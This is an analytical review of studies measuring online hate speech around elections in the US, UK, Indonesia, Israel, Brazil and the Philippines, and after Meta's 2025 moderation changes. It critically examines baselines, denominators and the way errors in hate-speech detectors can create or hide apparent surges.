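The researchers tested whether the method worked on Twitter by applying it to the tweets of 48 well-known accounts. It classified every openly white nationalist account correctly but made a few mistakes, such as grouping the Republican senator John McCain with Trump's largest fan forum. On the three election collections, it showed no increase during the campaign and no effect of Trump's victory, though some short spikes appeared in the Clinton and random collections.

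This supports the first result well, but with two gaps. Nearly all the Reddit comments date from November 2016 or later, so the program may not recognise code words that users had dropped by then. The forums also centred on race, while misogyny drove the biggest spikes in the political tweets. The second method is therefore better evidence about white nationalist language than about hate speech as a whole. Siegel and colleagues also leave open whether hate rose on other platforms.

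### Links between hate communities in 2020

*U.S. Election Hardens Hate Universe* (Verma, Sear and Johnson, 2024) found large jumps around the next presidential election in communities on Telegram, Gab, 4chan, YouTube, Twitter and other sites. The paper is a version of *How U.S. Presidential elections strengthen global hate networks*, the study behind IFLScience's headline about a more hateful internet.

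Several specialists reviewed the recent activity of online communities, such as Telegram channels and Gab groups. A community was listed if they judged that its activity showed extreme racial identitarianism or hate towards a group covered by the FBI's definition of hate crime. The researchers counted a link whenever a member of a listed community shared content from another community. There were 41.6% more new links on election day, 3 November 2020, than on 1 November. On 7 November, when news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner, there were 68% more. An even larger spike surrounded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

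These numbers are consistent with the 2016 result because links between hate channels can increase without any increase in hateful posts. Suppose members of two hate channels write 100 hateful posts a day on a platform with 10,000 daily posts. On an ordinary day, 20 of the 100 posts share something from the other channel, and on election day 40 do. The number of links doubles, but there are still 100 hateful posts, or 1% of the total.

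Slurs could also surge without any new links if thousands of people outside the hate channels started posting them. Shared items aren't necessarily hateful either, since members of these channels presumably passed on vote counts and news too on election night. The study didn't compare these channels with ordinary communities, so it can't show how much of the rise reflects a general increase in sharing.

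The baselines are also limited to single days. The researchers measure the daily rises around the election against 1 November, a Sunday, and those around the Capitol attack against New Year's Day. Links involving Telegram went from 592 in the first three days of November to 2,366 in the next four, which the researchers report as a 299% increase. Because the second period is a day longer, the daily average only tripled, from 197 to 592, a 200% rise.

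Verma and colleagues measured hate more directly by using a language-processing model to sort the communities' posts into seven kinds of hate. Between 2–6 November and 7–11 November, anti-immigrant content rose by 269.5%, antisemitic content by about 118% and hate based on ethnicity by about 99%. The first period includes election day, so these rises come on top of any increase the vote had already caused. But the figures are percentages without post totals, and they cover communities that the researchers had selected for being hateful.

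The paper's larger claim is that elections "harden" the network, meaning that hate communities become more tightly connected. The evidence for the vote itself is modest. The clustering coefficient, which measures the tendency of communities to form connected groups of three, rose from 0.012 to 0.014. It reached 0.032 after the Capitol attack.

### The run-up to the vote

Margetts, Vidgen and Hale collected 5.1 million tweets sent to candidates in the last week of the campaign for the UK general election of 12 December 2019. They scored the tweets with Perspective and measured the number and share of toxic ones hour by hour. Perspective rated 103,837 tweets, or 2%, as toxic. These went to 939 of the 2,620 candidates, with 36,967 sent to Boris Johnson. Nearly 4% of the tweets he received were toxic, compared with 1.6% for the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn.

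The number of toxic tweets spiked three times: on 6 December, when Johnson and Corbyn debated on the BBC; on 9 December, around the BBC's *Question Time*; and on election day. When the researchers divided by the total number of tweets to candidates each hour, only election day still stood out. The two broadcasts had drawn more tweets, with about the usual share of them toxic, while on election day that share also rose.

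Some of the hostility was aimed at people who had done little to provoke it. Diane Abbott, a senior Labour politician, went to vote wearing two left shoes, and the press noticed. Of the toxic tweets she received, 63% came that day. Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate speech, so that figure may include mockery of her shoes, although Abbott, who is Black, also frequently received racist and sexist abuse.

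Margetts and colleagues also found that candidates who received more tweets tended to receive a smaller proportion of toxic ones, with Johnson a notable exception. One would expect this pattern if sudden fame brings in many people who are merely curious. The data cover a single week, so they can't show whether that week was worse than an ordinary one. The study's 2% also can't be compared with the 4.5% that Gorrell and colleagues reported for abuse of MPs near the same election, because the two teams used different detectors and collected replies to different people.

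Monash University's *Rising Levels of Hate Speech on Social Media During the 2024 Election* reports a "significant increase" in hate speech during Indonesia's 2024 campaign. The university's Data & Democracy Research Hub and the Alliance of Independent Journalists Indonesia monitored X, Facebook, Instagram and some online news from 1 September 2023 to January 2024, and displayed the results on an "AI-based" dashboard. The announcement doesn't give the size of the increase, a baseline or the total number of posts, and it doesn't explain how the software recognises hate speech.

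The monitoring found 51.2% of the hate speech on Twitter, 45.15% on Facebook and 3.34% on Instagram. Those figures could reflect where Indonesians post hate speech or where the software could collect the most text. The monitoring ended before the vote on 14 February, so it could not have caught a spike on election day.

Violent threats and wishes of harm in replies to posts by ten candidates on X rose fivefold in the run-up to the US midterms of November 2026, according to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The candidates were running in battleground races from Michigan to Texas, and the researchers found hundreds of replies calling for violence. Christopher reports the research in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, a Los Angeles Times article that calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The article doesn't give the baseline period, the total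 number of replies, or CCDH's method for identifying threats.

A fivefold rise that ends in the hundreds starts from small numbers, so a few persistent users or one notorious candidate could account for much of it. It is also impossible to tell whether threats became a larger share of the replies.

CCDH and Meta also disagreed in 2026, with CCDH using a count and Meta a share. According to Christopher, CCDH found in June that violent threats and hate against US politicians on Facebook had quadrupled after Meta ended its fact-checking programme in January 2025. A Meta spokesperson replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both statements could be true, because Meta estimates prevalence as a share of what users see across the whole platform, and politicians' comment sections are a tiny part of that. Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct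 in January 2025, so some posts that CCDH counted may no longer break the rule.

### After the result

The sharpest rise in these cases came after polling ended. Israel voted on 27 October 2026, and over the next two days FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, recorded a 428% increase in posts on X hostile to Arab citizens. The count peaked at 9,069 posts on 29 October. Arab News' *Anti-Arab online hate speech surged around Israeli election, report says* (2026) dates the rise from election day to 29 October, which would put the count on election day at about 1,700. Bokra, an Arabic-language news site in Israel, gives the fullest description of FakeReporter's method in *«فايك ريبورتر»: ارتفاع الخطاب المعادي للعرب على «إكس» بنسبة 428% عقب الانتخابات* (2026).

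The baseline is therefore a single, unusual day. FakeReporter's search combined words for Arabs with expressions of hostility, exclusion or violence, and with accusations that someone had stolen the election. People have much less reason to make that accusation before the votes are in, so part of the 428% must come from a new subject that the search was designed to catch.

The search could also match posts that reported the accusation or called it a lie. Bokra mentions no check by human readers or a classifier and gives no total for posts on X in those days, so neither the number of hateful posts nor their share is known.

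There is still good reason to think hostility grew. FakeReporter found three patterns in the posts it collected: claims that Arabs had committed fraud, claims linking Arab citizens and their parties to Hamas, and rejection of Arab participation in politics, including demands to restrict Arabs' right to vote. False claims about a party's conduct aren't hate speech under the United Nations' or Meta's definitions, but a demand to take the vote away from an ethnic group falls under Meta's ban on calls for exclusion.

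On 29 October, the day of the peak, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted that the election had been stolen. About 1.2 million people viewed the post. EconoTimes' *FakeReporter Finds Anti-Arab Sentiment on X Rose More Than 400%* (2026) notes, citing the Guardian, that Israel's Central Elections Committee had publicly refuted the fraud allegations. It is impossible to tell from daily totals whether Netanyahu's post contributed to the surge or followed it.

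The anger spread to the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority, many of whom serve in the Israeli army. *Anti-Druze hate doubles after elections, spread by pro-government accounts*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports another FakeReporter count, in which online hate against the Druze rose by 106% between 27 and 30 October. The group also found 952 posts mentioning the Druze in five days, all from accounts it had already classed as part of a pro-government "poison machine". A mention is not necessarily hateful, and the count doesn't cover other accounts on X. Some of the posts called the Druze traitors to Netanyahu, although his party's share of the Druze vote had risen from 11% to 16% since 2022. Most posts demanding their expulsion had only a few dozen views.

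*Votes under Suspicion*, by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, reports hate speech as a share of total posts and comments, which FakeReporter's figure does not, but it doesn't show a spike. 7amleh used a language model to gather 30,808 Hebrew posts, with their comments, from Facebook, X and TikTok between 1 August and 27 October, and people reviewed part of the sample. Of all the Hebrew posts and comments, 6.7% contained incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel. Among those that discussed whether Arab parties should join the governing coalition, 43% contained hostile rhetoric.

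The group deliberately stopped on election day, so its period overlaps with FakeReporter's by one day and can't be used to confirm or refute the later jump. The gap between 6.7% and 43% suggests that the hate share depends heavily on the subject of a discussion. If the argument over the result shifted many conversations to whether Arab parties should have a say in government, the hate share could have risen sharply without users becoming more hostile on that subject.

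A yearly average is a poor way to look for a spike, as an older count by the same group shows. +972 Magazine's *Anti-Palestinian incitement spikes online with Israeli election season* describes 7amleh's findings for 2019, when Israel held two elections. About 495,000 of 5.4 million Hebrew posts, or 9%, contained violent or racist language about Palestinians or Arabs. The article puts the increase over 2018 at 14%, but it also says that such posts appeared every 64 seconds instead of every 66, an increase of about 3%. Neither figure can show whether hate speech clustered around the two votes. The 9% also isn't comparable with the 6.7% for 2026, because the 2019 count seems to have covered only posts that mentioned Palestinians or Arabs.

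The United States held its midterms a week after Israel's election, and the aftermath was calmer. *After the Vote* summarizes several weeks of monitoring by Open Measures, a company that makes tools for tracking harmful content online. On election day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and machine errors at polling stations and suggested they were deliberate. On election night, many of the same accounts switched to claiming that the reported totals were implausible. The rumours subsided after President Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. His later posts doubting voting machines excited only some commentators and activists. Tension rose within conservative communities after the Republican losses but did not lead to disruptive action offline.

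Open Measures monitored threats and unrest, so its findings are about rumours and mobilisation. Its account of the rumours gives no daily counts, baseline or share, so it is not evidence that hate speech stayed flat. Violent talk can occur without violence, and Christopher quotes Facebook posts from the day after the vote that called for armed conflict with Muslims and socialists.

Fraud rumours circulated in both countries. In Israel, the prime minister claimed fraud, and hostile posts about the alleged culprits multiplied. In the US, the president at first accepted the outcome, and the fraud claims lost force. The rumours alone therefore don't explain the difference. But two cases with different measures can't establish that leaders do, and the US had seen the opposite in 2020.

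### What the spikes have in common

The table shows what each of the measurements compares with what.

| Election | What rose | Baseline | Denominator | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016 | Hate share, for short periods | The rest of the two years | All tweets in each collection | Word list with a classifier, then similarity to Reddit forums |
| UK 2019 | Toxic share of tweets to candidates, on election day | Other hours of the last week | All tweets to candidates in each hour | Perspective |
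| US 2020 | Links from hate communities, by 41.6% and then 68% | 1 November 2020 | None | Specialists' list of communities |
| Indonesia 2024 | Hate speech, by an unstated amount | Not given | Not given | "AI-based", no details |
| Israel 2026, before the vote | Nothing, as the study measured a level of 6.7% | None | All Hebrew posts and comments collected | Language model, partly checked by people |
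| Israel 2026, after the vote | Hostile posts about Arabs on X, by 428% | Election day | Not given | Keyword search |
| US 2026 | Threats in replies to ten candidates, fivefold | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Only the 2016 and 2019 studies track the share of hate speech over time, and they found the fewest or shortest rises. The largest percentage increases come from counts with short or unstated baselines. Those counts may still be accurate, but the size of the 2026 spikes can't be reliably compared with that of the 2016 ones.

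The spikes vary in size, but most coincide with an open dispute, such as a televised debate, a court ruling, a firing or a contested result. Voting day is another such moment, though in 2016 it was not the most hateful one. Disputes about who really holds power seem to attract hate against minorities in particular. CyberWell's *Antisemitism Online Amid National Elections (2024-2025)* found more antisemitism around elections in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, much of it portraying politicians as "puppets" of Jewish interests. But CyberWell began monitoring in late 2023, shortly after the war in Gaza started, so the effect of the elections is hard to separate from that of the war.

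Many spikes also centre on one person or group that suddenly became famous or fell under suspicion. Yates had just lost her job when the abuse came, Abbott had gone out to vote, and El-Sayed had won a primary. Arab citizens of Israel had voted in an election that the prime minister then called stolen. Each time, many people learned of the target at once, and some of them were hostile.

Sudden attention can trigger abuse outside election campaigns too. Ginzburg (2026), in *מהכפשות ברשת ועד איומים*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes a FakeReporter study of more than a million tweets about journalists and media outlets. One news event was enough to set off thousands of posts within hours, and the abuse sometimes spread to the journalist's family.

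Waves that build within hours are easy to miss or exaggerate, depending on the interval used to measure them. If hateful posts run at five times their normal level for two days and then return to normal, a group that publishes totals for 30-day months would report a rise of 27%, while one that compares the peak with the day before would report a rise of 400%.

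## Rises that outlast the vote, and what might cause them

The spikes in hate speech on American Twitter around the 2016 election soon faded, but in Brazil and the Philippines the share of hate speech stayed above its earlier level for more than a year after the vote. In the United States, hateful Facebook comments to members of Congress multiplied in the first half of 2025, after the 2024 election.

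There are three main explanations for a lasting rise. An election result may change what people think they can say in public. Campaigns or governments may run organised accounts that go on posting hate after the vote. Platforms may also remove less, so that more of what people write stays visible. Each would leave different traces in the data:

| Explanation | Who posts the extra hate | When the rise starts | What else to expect |
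|---|---|---|---|
| Changed norms | Many people, some of whom had never done so | When the result becomes known | A larger rise where the result surprised people most |
| Organised accounts | A small number of very active accounts | When a campaign builds its network | The same messages on many pages |
| Less removal | The same people as before | When the platform changes its practice | No matching rise on other platforms |

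More than one of these causes can operate at once. For example, paid accounts could make hate look common and so persuade ordinary users that it is acceptable.

### Brazil's surprise result

The best evidence for changed norms comes from Brazil. Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right candidate known for insulting remarks about women and gay people, won 46% of the vote in the first round of the presidential election on 7 October 2018. Polls had predicted about 35%. He won the second round on 28 October and took office on 1 January 2019.

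Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo (2026) argue in *Hate in the Tropics* that this surprise changed what Brazilians thought they could say. They draw on the spiral of silence, a theory that people keep quiet about a view they believe few others share because they fear isolation. Someone hostile to gay people in a town with few Bolsonaro supporters may have kept quiet for this reason. The national result showed that the view was more common than it had seemed. If the theory is right, hate speech should have risen most where Bolsonaro was least popular.

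The researchers collected 37.6 million tweets in Portuguese, posted from July 2017 to December 2019 with a location in Brazil. To limit the volume, they took only tweets posted on Mondays and left out retweets. They also dropped accounts created after 2017, which removed any bots set up for the campaign. They collected the tweets in 2022 and 2023, so the data lacks any that users or Twitter had deleted by then.

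The study used two detectors. One was the language model BERT, trained on 5,668 labelled tweets from early 2017. On tweets held back from training, it had a precision of 79% and a recall of 77%. The other was a word list divided into homophobia, racism, sexism, general insults and two political categories.

BERT flagged an average of 8% of tweets as hateful between July 2017 and July 2018 and 9% in 2019, an increase of about 3,000 tweets a day. The share rose in 25 of the 27 states. The largest peaks came on the Mondays right after each round of voting. Two smaller peaks fell on match days during the 2018 World Cup, so the baseline period was not unusually calm.

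To test whether the result had caused any of this, Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo used a version of difference-in-differences. Every municipality learned the same national result, so none could serve as an untouched comparison group. They compared municipalities by how well Bolsonaro had done there in the first round, which ranged from 3% to 79%:

hate share = β × (after the election) × (Bolsonaro's vote share) + municipality effect + month effect + error

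The municipality effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a town where people always post more hate. The month effect removes anything that changed across all of Brazil in the same month. β is estimated from the remaining variation and is negative if hate rose less where Bolsonaro was more popular. The researchers left out August to October 2018 so that the campaign would not affect the estimate.

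The table gives their main results. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much a quantity typically varies around its average.

| Outcome | Effect of a vote share 1 SD higher | Municipalities with below-median support, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hate share, BERT | −0.033 SD | +0.039 SD |
| Hate share, word list | −0.018 SD | +0.014 SD, not distinguishable from zero |
| Share of users posting hate, BERT | −1.6 percentage points | +5.1 percentage points |
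| Share of users posting hate, word list | −1.2 percentage points | +3.7 percentage points |
| Homophobic tweets | −0.037 SD | +0.050 SD |
| Sexist tweets | −0.017 SD | +0.023 SD |
| Racist tweets | +0.003 SD, not distinguishable from zero | −0.017 SD, not distinguishable from zero |

The effects on the hate share are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. Rio de Janeiro gave Bolsonaro 58.3% of its vote and produced about 32,000 tweets on a typical weekday. According to the researchers, a similar city where he had won ten points less would have seen 40 to 50 more hateful tweets a day. That is about 0.14% of the city's tweets, compared with a national rise of one percentage point.

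The researchers also reran the analysis with 23 false election dates. For BERT's overall hate share, the true date gave a stronger result than any false one. For homophobic tweets (p = 0.125) and sexist tweets (p = 0.292), some false dates produced effects at least as strong as the true date's.

The finding about racism is weak evidence either way, because the list of racist terms includes the Portuguese words for "black", "mosque" and "people", as well as ordinary names for residents of Rio and São Paulo. *Hate in the Tropics* (Marino-Fages and Martínez, 2025), an earlier version of the study, named racism as a driver of the surge alongside homophobia and sexism, but the 2026 version does not.

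### Were the posters new?

Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo conclude that the rise came mainly from people who had not posted hate before. This is what the theory predicts, since a lower social penalty for hate should draw in people who had been holding back. Their evidence is that the share of users in each municipality who posted any hate rose more where Bolsonaro was less popular. However, that share also rises when people who already posted hate occasionally do so in more months, even if nobody new starts.

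The size of the effect is also puzzling. The gap between the two halves of the country's municipalities is 5.1 points, but in the researchers' breakdown by gender, the share of users posting hate rose by less than one percentage point in every group. Small towns may have changed far more than big cities, and the regression gives them equal weight. Or the coefficient may be in standard deviations, like those for the hate share, rather than percentage points.

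The researchers also followed about 76,000 individual users. Of these, 62,370 had already posted at least one flagged tweet before the election, so most were not new to posting them. Among those 62,370, Bolsonaro's local vote share made no difference to how much their hate share changed.

The other 13,902 users had posted no hate before the election. Their hate share rose more where Bolsonaro was more popular, by 0.051 SD for each SD of vote share. Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo take this to mean that newcomers adopt the tone of the place where they live. Chance may be a simpler explanation. Users selected because they had posted no hate can only stay at zero or go up, and they would tend to move towards the local average, which was higher in Bolsonaro's strongholds.

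Other results support the idea of changed norms more directly. The share of users posting hate rose by 10.1% among accounts with men's names (from 8.9% to 9.8%) and by 6.1% among accounts with women's names. It rose by only 3.3% among accounts whose gender the researchers could not identify from the name. Many of those accounts are probably pseudonymous, so their owners already had less reputation to lose. The rise also appeared among users with few and many followers, so a handful of organised accounts is an unlikely cause. The share of Bolsonaro's own tweets that BERT flagged fell during the campaign and after his victory, so people were not simply copying his latest tweets.

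### Differences between places and the national total

The Brazilian comparison shows that hate rose more in some places than in others, but not how much of the national rise Bolsonaro's victory caused. The month effects remove every change that all municipalities shared, including any effect of his victory that was the same everywhere. The estimate would be the same whether the hate share rose by 1.1 points in towns where he was unpopular and 0.9 elsewhere, or rose by 0.1 points in the first group and fell by 0.1 in the second.

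The rise from 8% to 9% is therefore a plain before-and-after comparison, though a better one than most because the baseline and follow-up each last a year. But by then Brazil had a new government, which gave people new things to argue about, and some users had left Twitter. Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo acknowledge that the national trend alone cannot establish a cause, and that growing hate speech may have helped Bolsonaro win.

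The differences between places also have rival explanations. Bolsonaro's opponents, who were most numerous where he did badly, may have tweeted quotes of his remarks about gay people after the election to condemn them. A word list would flag those tweets as homophobic. The researchers found no similar pattern for political insults, which is evidence against a general increase in political fighting but not against this explanation.

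People's attitudes may also have changed, not only their willingness to express them. The researchers compared surveys of 107 municipalities from 2017 and 2019. In 2017, homophobic attitudes were stronger in places where Bolsonaro later did well, but by 2019 that link had disappeared. Respondents in other places had become either more prejudiced or more willing to admit their prejudice to an interviewer.

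Siegel and colleagues found no lasting rise in hate speech on Twitter after the 2016 US election. Changed norms should have produced one there too, since another candidate with a record of inflammatory remarks had won against expectations. One possible reason is that social norms may matter more where formal institutions are weak, a point Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo raise in explaining why Brazil is worth studying.

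### The Philippines and organised accounts

Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in May 2016 after a campaign that relied heavily on Facebook. Hosamane and Garimella (2025) report in *Hate Speech Campaigns in the 2016 Philippine Elections on Facebook* that over 12% of comments on political pages contained hate speech, most of it from Duterte's supporters. They also argue that ordinary users began to imitate the most active accounts.

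The data came from journalists at the Philippine news site Rappler. They started with 26 Facebook groups they had identified as run by paid political operatives, then added groups and pages that members of those groups shared. The final list had 1,285 groups and pages, with about 400 million comments. Over half of the pages supported Duterte, 9.9% opposed him and 18.4% were neutral, mostly news sites.

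The 12% therefore describes a set of pages that grew out of known troll groups, not Facebook in the Philippines as a whole. The researchers also defined hate speech broadly, including trolling and profanity, so much of what they counted would be abuse or just swearing by this report's definitions. The detector applied their definition well, however, as about 93% of the 1,000 flagged comments they checked by hand were correct.

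The hateful share of comments was around 10% before the election. It rose from January 2016 and stayed high until the data end in March 2018, almost two years after the vote. At the height of the campaign, there were over 100,000 hateful comments a day. The share rose as well as the count, so more commenting alone doesn't explain the increase.

In *Dissecting Hate Speech Campaigns in the 2016 Philippine Elections on Facebook*, the preprint of the same study, Hosamane and Garimella tested whether Duterte's actions caused the rise. They fitted an interrupted time series to comments by 58,700 of his supporters. The hateful share of comments jumped when his official campaign began in February 2016 and continued to climb. But the series covers four years, and a lasting rise that began around the start of 2016 would produce a jump at almost any nearby date they chose.

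Tests of single events gave weaker results. On 31 May 2016, Duterte publicly justified the killing of journalists he considered corrupt, and his supporters' hateful share went down. His personal attack on Senator Leila de Lima that August had no clear effect. The share fell after he promised on 28 October to stop swearing, but he broke the promise within a week, which left few days to measure. If Duterte's words directly set the tone for his followers, the first two events should have raised the share. Hosamane and Garimella suggest that his attacks were so constant that no single one stood out.

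### How the researchers infer coordination

To find out who posted the hate, the researchers classified users by hashtags such as #isupportduterte. They could label 66,750 people, who made up 0.4% of all users but wrote 10.3% of the comments. Duterte's supporters wrote 93.1% of the hateful comments from this group.

The pro-Duterte group wrote 93% of the hateful comments, but its 58,700 people were also 88% of everyone the researchers had labelled, so they would have written 88% of those comments if both sides had posted them at the same rate. Per person, they posted nearly twice as many hateful comments as the others, a much smaller difference than 93 to 7.

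Hosamane and Garimella looked for coordination by searching for near-identical messages. They treated each message that appeared more than 50 times as a campaign, and found 5,673 campaigns. Duterte's supporters took part in 46.7% of them and his opponents in 10.1%. About a fifth involved hate speech.

Repetition is weak evidence of organisation. Fans copy slogans, and one person can paste the same comment on dozens of pages. In half of the 5,673 cases, the researchers counted no more than two users posting the message. Some cases were much larger, and the biggest involved about 3,300 users on 113 pages, which looks more like an organised effort but could also be a popular chain message. The paper doesn't use payment records or show that the accounts acted on instructions. Stronger evidence that paid trolls existed comes from interviews by other researchers and from Rappler's reporting.

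Repeated messages also made up only a small part of the hate. The campaigns averaged 108 posts each, for a total of about 613,000 comments. At 32,000 a day, hateful comments on these pages totalled nearly 50 million. Even if every repeated message had been hateful, they would account for just over 1% of the hateful comments. This method would miss paid commenters who wrote something different each time, so organised accounts may have contributed more.

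### How they infer contagion

The claim that ordinary users copied trolls is based on a comparison of threads. The researchers ranked users by how central they were in a network of people and the pages they commented on. In threads started by the top 20%, 13.9% of replies were hateful, compared with 9.5% in threads started by the bottom 20%. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the timing of each post and how often people had shared it.

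That difference could arise without users copying one another. Very active users may choose more divisive subjects or post on pages where people are already angry. The ranking also measures activity, not trolling, so some of the top 20% may have posted no hate. Hosamane and Garimella found that highly central users were especially likely to reply to one another, so some of the extra hate in their threads may have come from other trolls rather than ordinary users.

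A direct test would follow ordinary users over time and check whether they posted more hate after first encountering a troll than similar users who had not encountered one. The Facebook data could have supported this, since they covered several years and identified who wrote each comment. The thread comparison is consistent with contagion but not strong evidence for it.

### Facebook after January 2025

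In January 2025, Meta announced a policy it called "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". It ended its US fact-checking programme, loosened its rules on speech about gender and sexuality, and stopped using many of the automated systems that searched for violations, relying more on users to report them. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) adds that Meta began to recommend political content more actively after previously limiting it.

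*Safety Off*, a June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), examined the effects of Meta's change to its speech rules. According to WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), CCDH chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and the six months after the change. It then used AI models to find comments likely to break Meta's rules on threats, hateful conduct or bullying. Ynetnews reports that the models were about 79% accurate.

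CCDH judged both periods by Meta's current rules, so the new definition of hateful conduct cannot explain the rise. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) puts the total number of abusive comments at 24,000 before the change and 78,000 after it. But the number of all comments in the sample also went up, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by those totals gives a smaller rise:

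| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Change in count | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 (0.08%) | 7,600 (0.14%) | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 (0.31%) | 30,000 (0.54%) | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 (0.71%) | 39,900 (0.71%) | 2.5 times | No change |

The number of hateful comments quadrupled, while their share of all comments rose by about 70%. More than half of the increase in hateful comments therefore reflects growth in the total number of comments, which may result from Meta's decision to recommend political content.

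Less removal could explain the higher share even if nobody wrote more hate. Meta's automated systems removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews. Suppose users write 100 hateful comments in each period, and Meta removes 58 in the first and 29 in the second. The number left visible rises from 42 to 71, or about 70%. Outsiders don't know what proportion Meta used to remove, so this example shows only that the explanation is possible.

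The flat figure for bullying is a problem for this explanation. Meta also cut back its automatic searches for bullying, so the share of bullying comments should have risen too. It would have stayed flat if the old systems had caught little bullying, or if something else was driving the threats and the hate.

The six months before Meta changed its rules include the November 2024 presidential election, and the six months after cover the start of Trump's second term. Changed norms after Trump's win, anger at the new government and weaker moderation could all have raised hate in the same months. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites figures and news reports on threats to members of Congress, including an Axios article that says they "skyrocketed" in 2025. The Capitol Police investigate threats from any source, not just Facebook, so a general rise suggests that Meta's rules were not the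 only cause.

CCDH's comparison has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of Meta's moderation changes from that of national politics. Replies to the same 100 politicians on other platforms, where moderation did not change in January 2025, could have served as one. National politics would be the more likely cause if hate had risen as much there as on Facebook, and Meta's changes would be more likely if it had stayed flat.

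### Meta's reply

eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports that Meta said hateful conduct had not become more prevalent in 2025, but declined to address CCDH's findings, saying it had not received the report before publication. Ynetnews notes that WIRED had sent Meta examples of the comments in advance, and that many of them disappeared shortly before the report came out. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules.

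CCDH's count and Meta's platform-wide share can both be accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 in every 10,000 views on Facebook are of hateful content, and that comments to members of Congress make up 1 in every 1,000 views before the change and 2.5 in every 1,000 after it. With the hateful shares from CCDH's sample, the extra hate would raise the overall figure from 2.0 to about 2.1 per 10,000 views, so a fourfold rise in hateful comments to Congress would barely show in Meta's total.

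The two also cover different periods and different kinds of content. A figure that "did not increase throughout 2025" could have jumped in January and stayed level for the rest of the year. Meta's statement is about hateful conduct, so it doesn't address the finding about violent threats.

Meta had made a similar claim earlier, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. Its quarterly report of May 2025 described the impact of the changes as minimal. But campaign groups including GLAAD, which advocates for LGBTQ people, concluded from a survey of more than 7,000 users that harmful content had surged. A survey can reveal harm that a platform-wide average hides, because hate concentrates on certain groups. It depends on what people notice and remember, though, and publicity about Meta's new rules may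 have made users more alert to hate.

### Moderation on X

Elon Musk cut the safety teams at X, then called Twitter, after buying the company in October 2022, when hateful tweets rose sharply. The US midterms took place on 8 November, less than two weeks after the purchase, so hate on the platform in those weeks could reflect the election, the new owner or both.

Experts interviewed by Christopher blame weaker moderation for the growth of online hate in recent years, including the fivefold rise in threats and wishes of harm to candidates on X before the 2026 midterms. Musk's moderation cuts may have raised the general level of such replies, but the cuts came years earlier, so they can't by themselves explain the rise as the vote approached.

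## How detector errors can create or hide a surge

A detector's error rates can change during a campaign. If it starts to flag more harmless posts, the reported hate share goes up even if people aren't posting more hate. If it starts to miss more hateful posts, a real surge can look small or disappear from the results.

### The share a detector reports

The posts that a detector flags are a mix of hateful posts it has caught and harmless posts it has flagged by mistake. With h for the true hate share, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

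reported share = r × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose that 1% of posts are hateful, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.3%. The detector correctly flags 0.8% of all posts and wrongly flags about 0.3%, so the reported share is 1.10%. This is close to the true share only because the false alarms roughly offset the hateful posts the detector misses. The table shows how three things that could happen in a campaign would affect the reported share.

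| Situation | True hate share | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported share | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 1% | 80% | 0.3% | 1.10% | |
| Heated talk, no more hate | 1% | 80% | 0.6% | 1.39% | +27% |
| Hate doubles, same wording | 2% | 80% | 0.3% | 1.89% | +73% |
| Hate doubles, new wording | 2% | 50% | 0.3% | 1.29% | +18% |

When arguments grow heated, people insult one another more, and detectors often mistake insults for hate. If that doubles the false-positive rate, the reported share of hateful posts rises by 27% even with no increase in hateful posts. If hate doubles but people switch to words that the detector doesn't recognise, the reported share rises by only 18%. If hate doubles and the error rates stay the same, the reported share rises by 73%, because the false alarms don't double along with the hate.

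False alarms distort measurements more when hate is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are mistakes. Errors therefore tend to raise the measured share, and Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting the rise as real, its staff run the detector again on the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to specialists.

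### Correcting the reported share

Researchers who know the error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

h = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the pre-campaign figures, it gives (1.10% − 0.3%) / (80% − 0.3%), or about 1%, which is the true rate.

The correction works only if r and f are right for the posts it is applied to. Suppose researchers measured both before the campaign and applied them to posts from the final weeks. In the heated-talk case, they would estimate a hate share of 1.37%, a false surge of 37%. That is worse than the uncorrected 27%, because subtracting the same 0.3 points from both periods shrinks the lower figure proportionally more. In the new-wording case, they would estimate 1.25%, so a doubling of hate would look like a 25% rise.

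Scoring more posts would not show which of h, r or f had changed, because the detector returns one number and a change in any of them can move it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how much web text AI has written, has the same limit. It allows for detector drift across a whole language but not within smaller groups of pages, where drift looks the same as a change in the amount of AI text.

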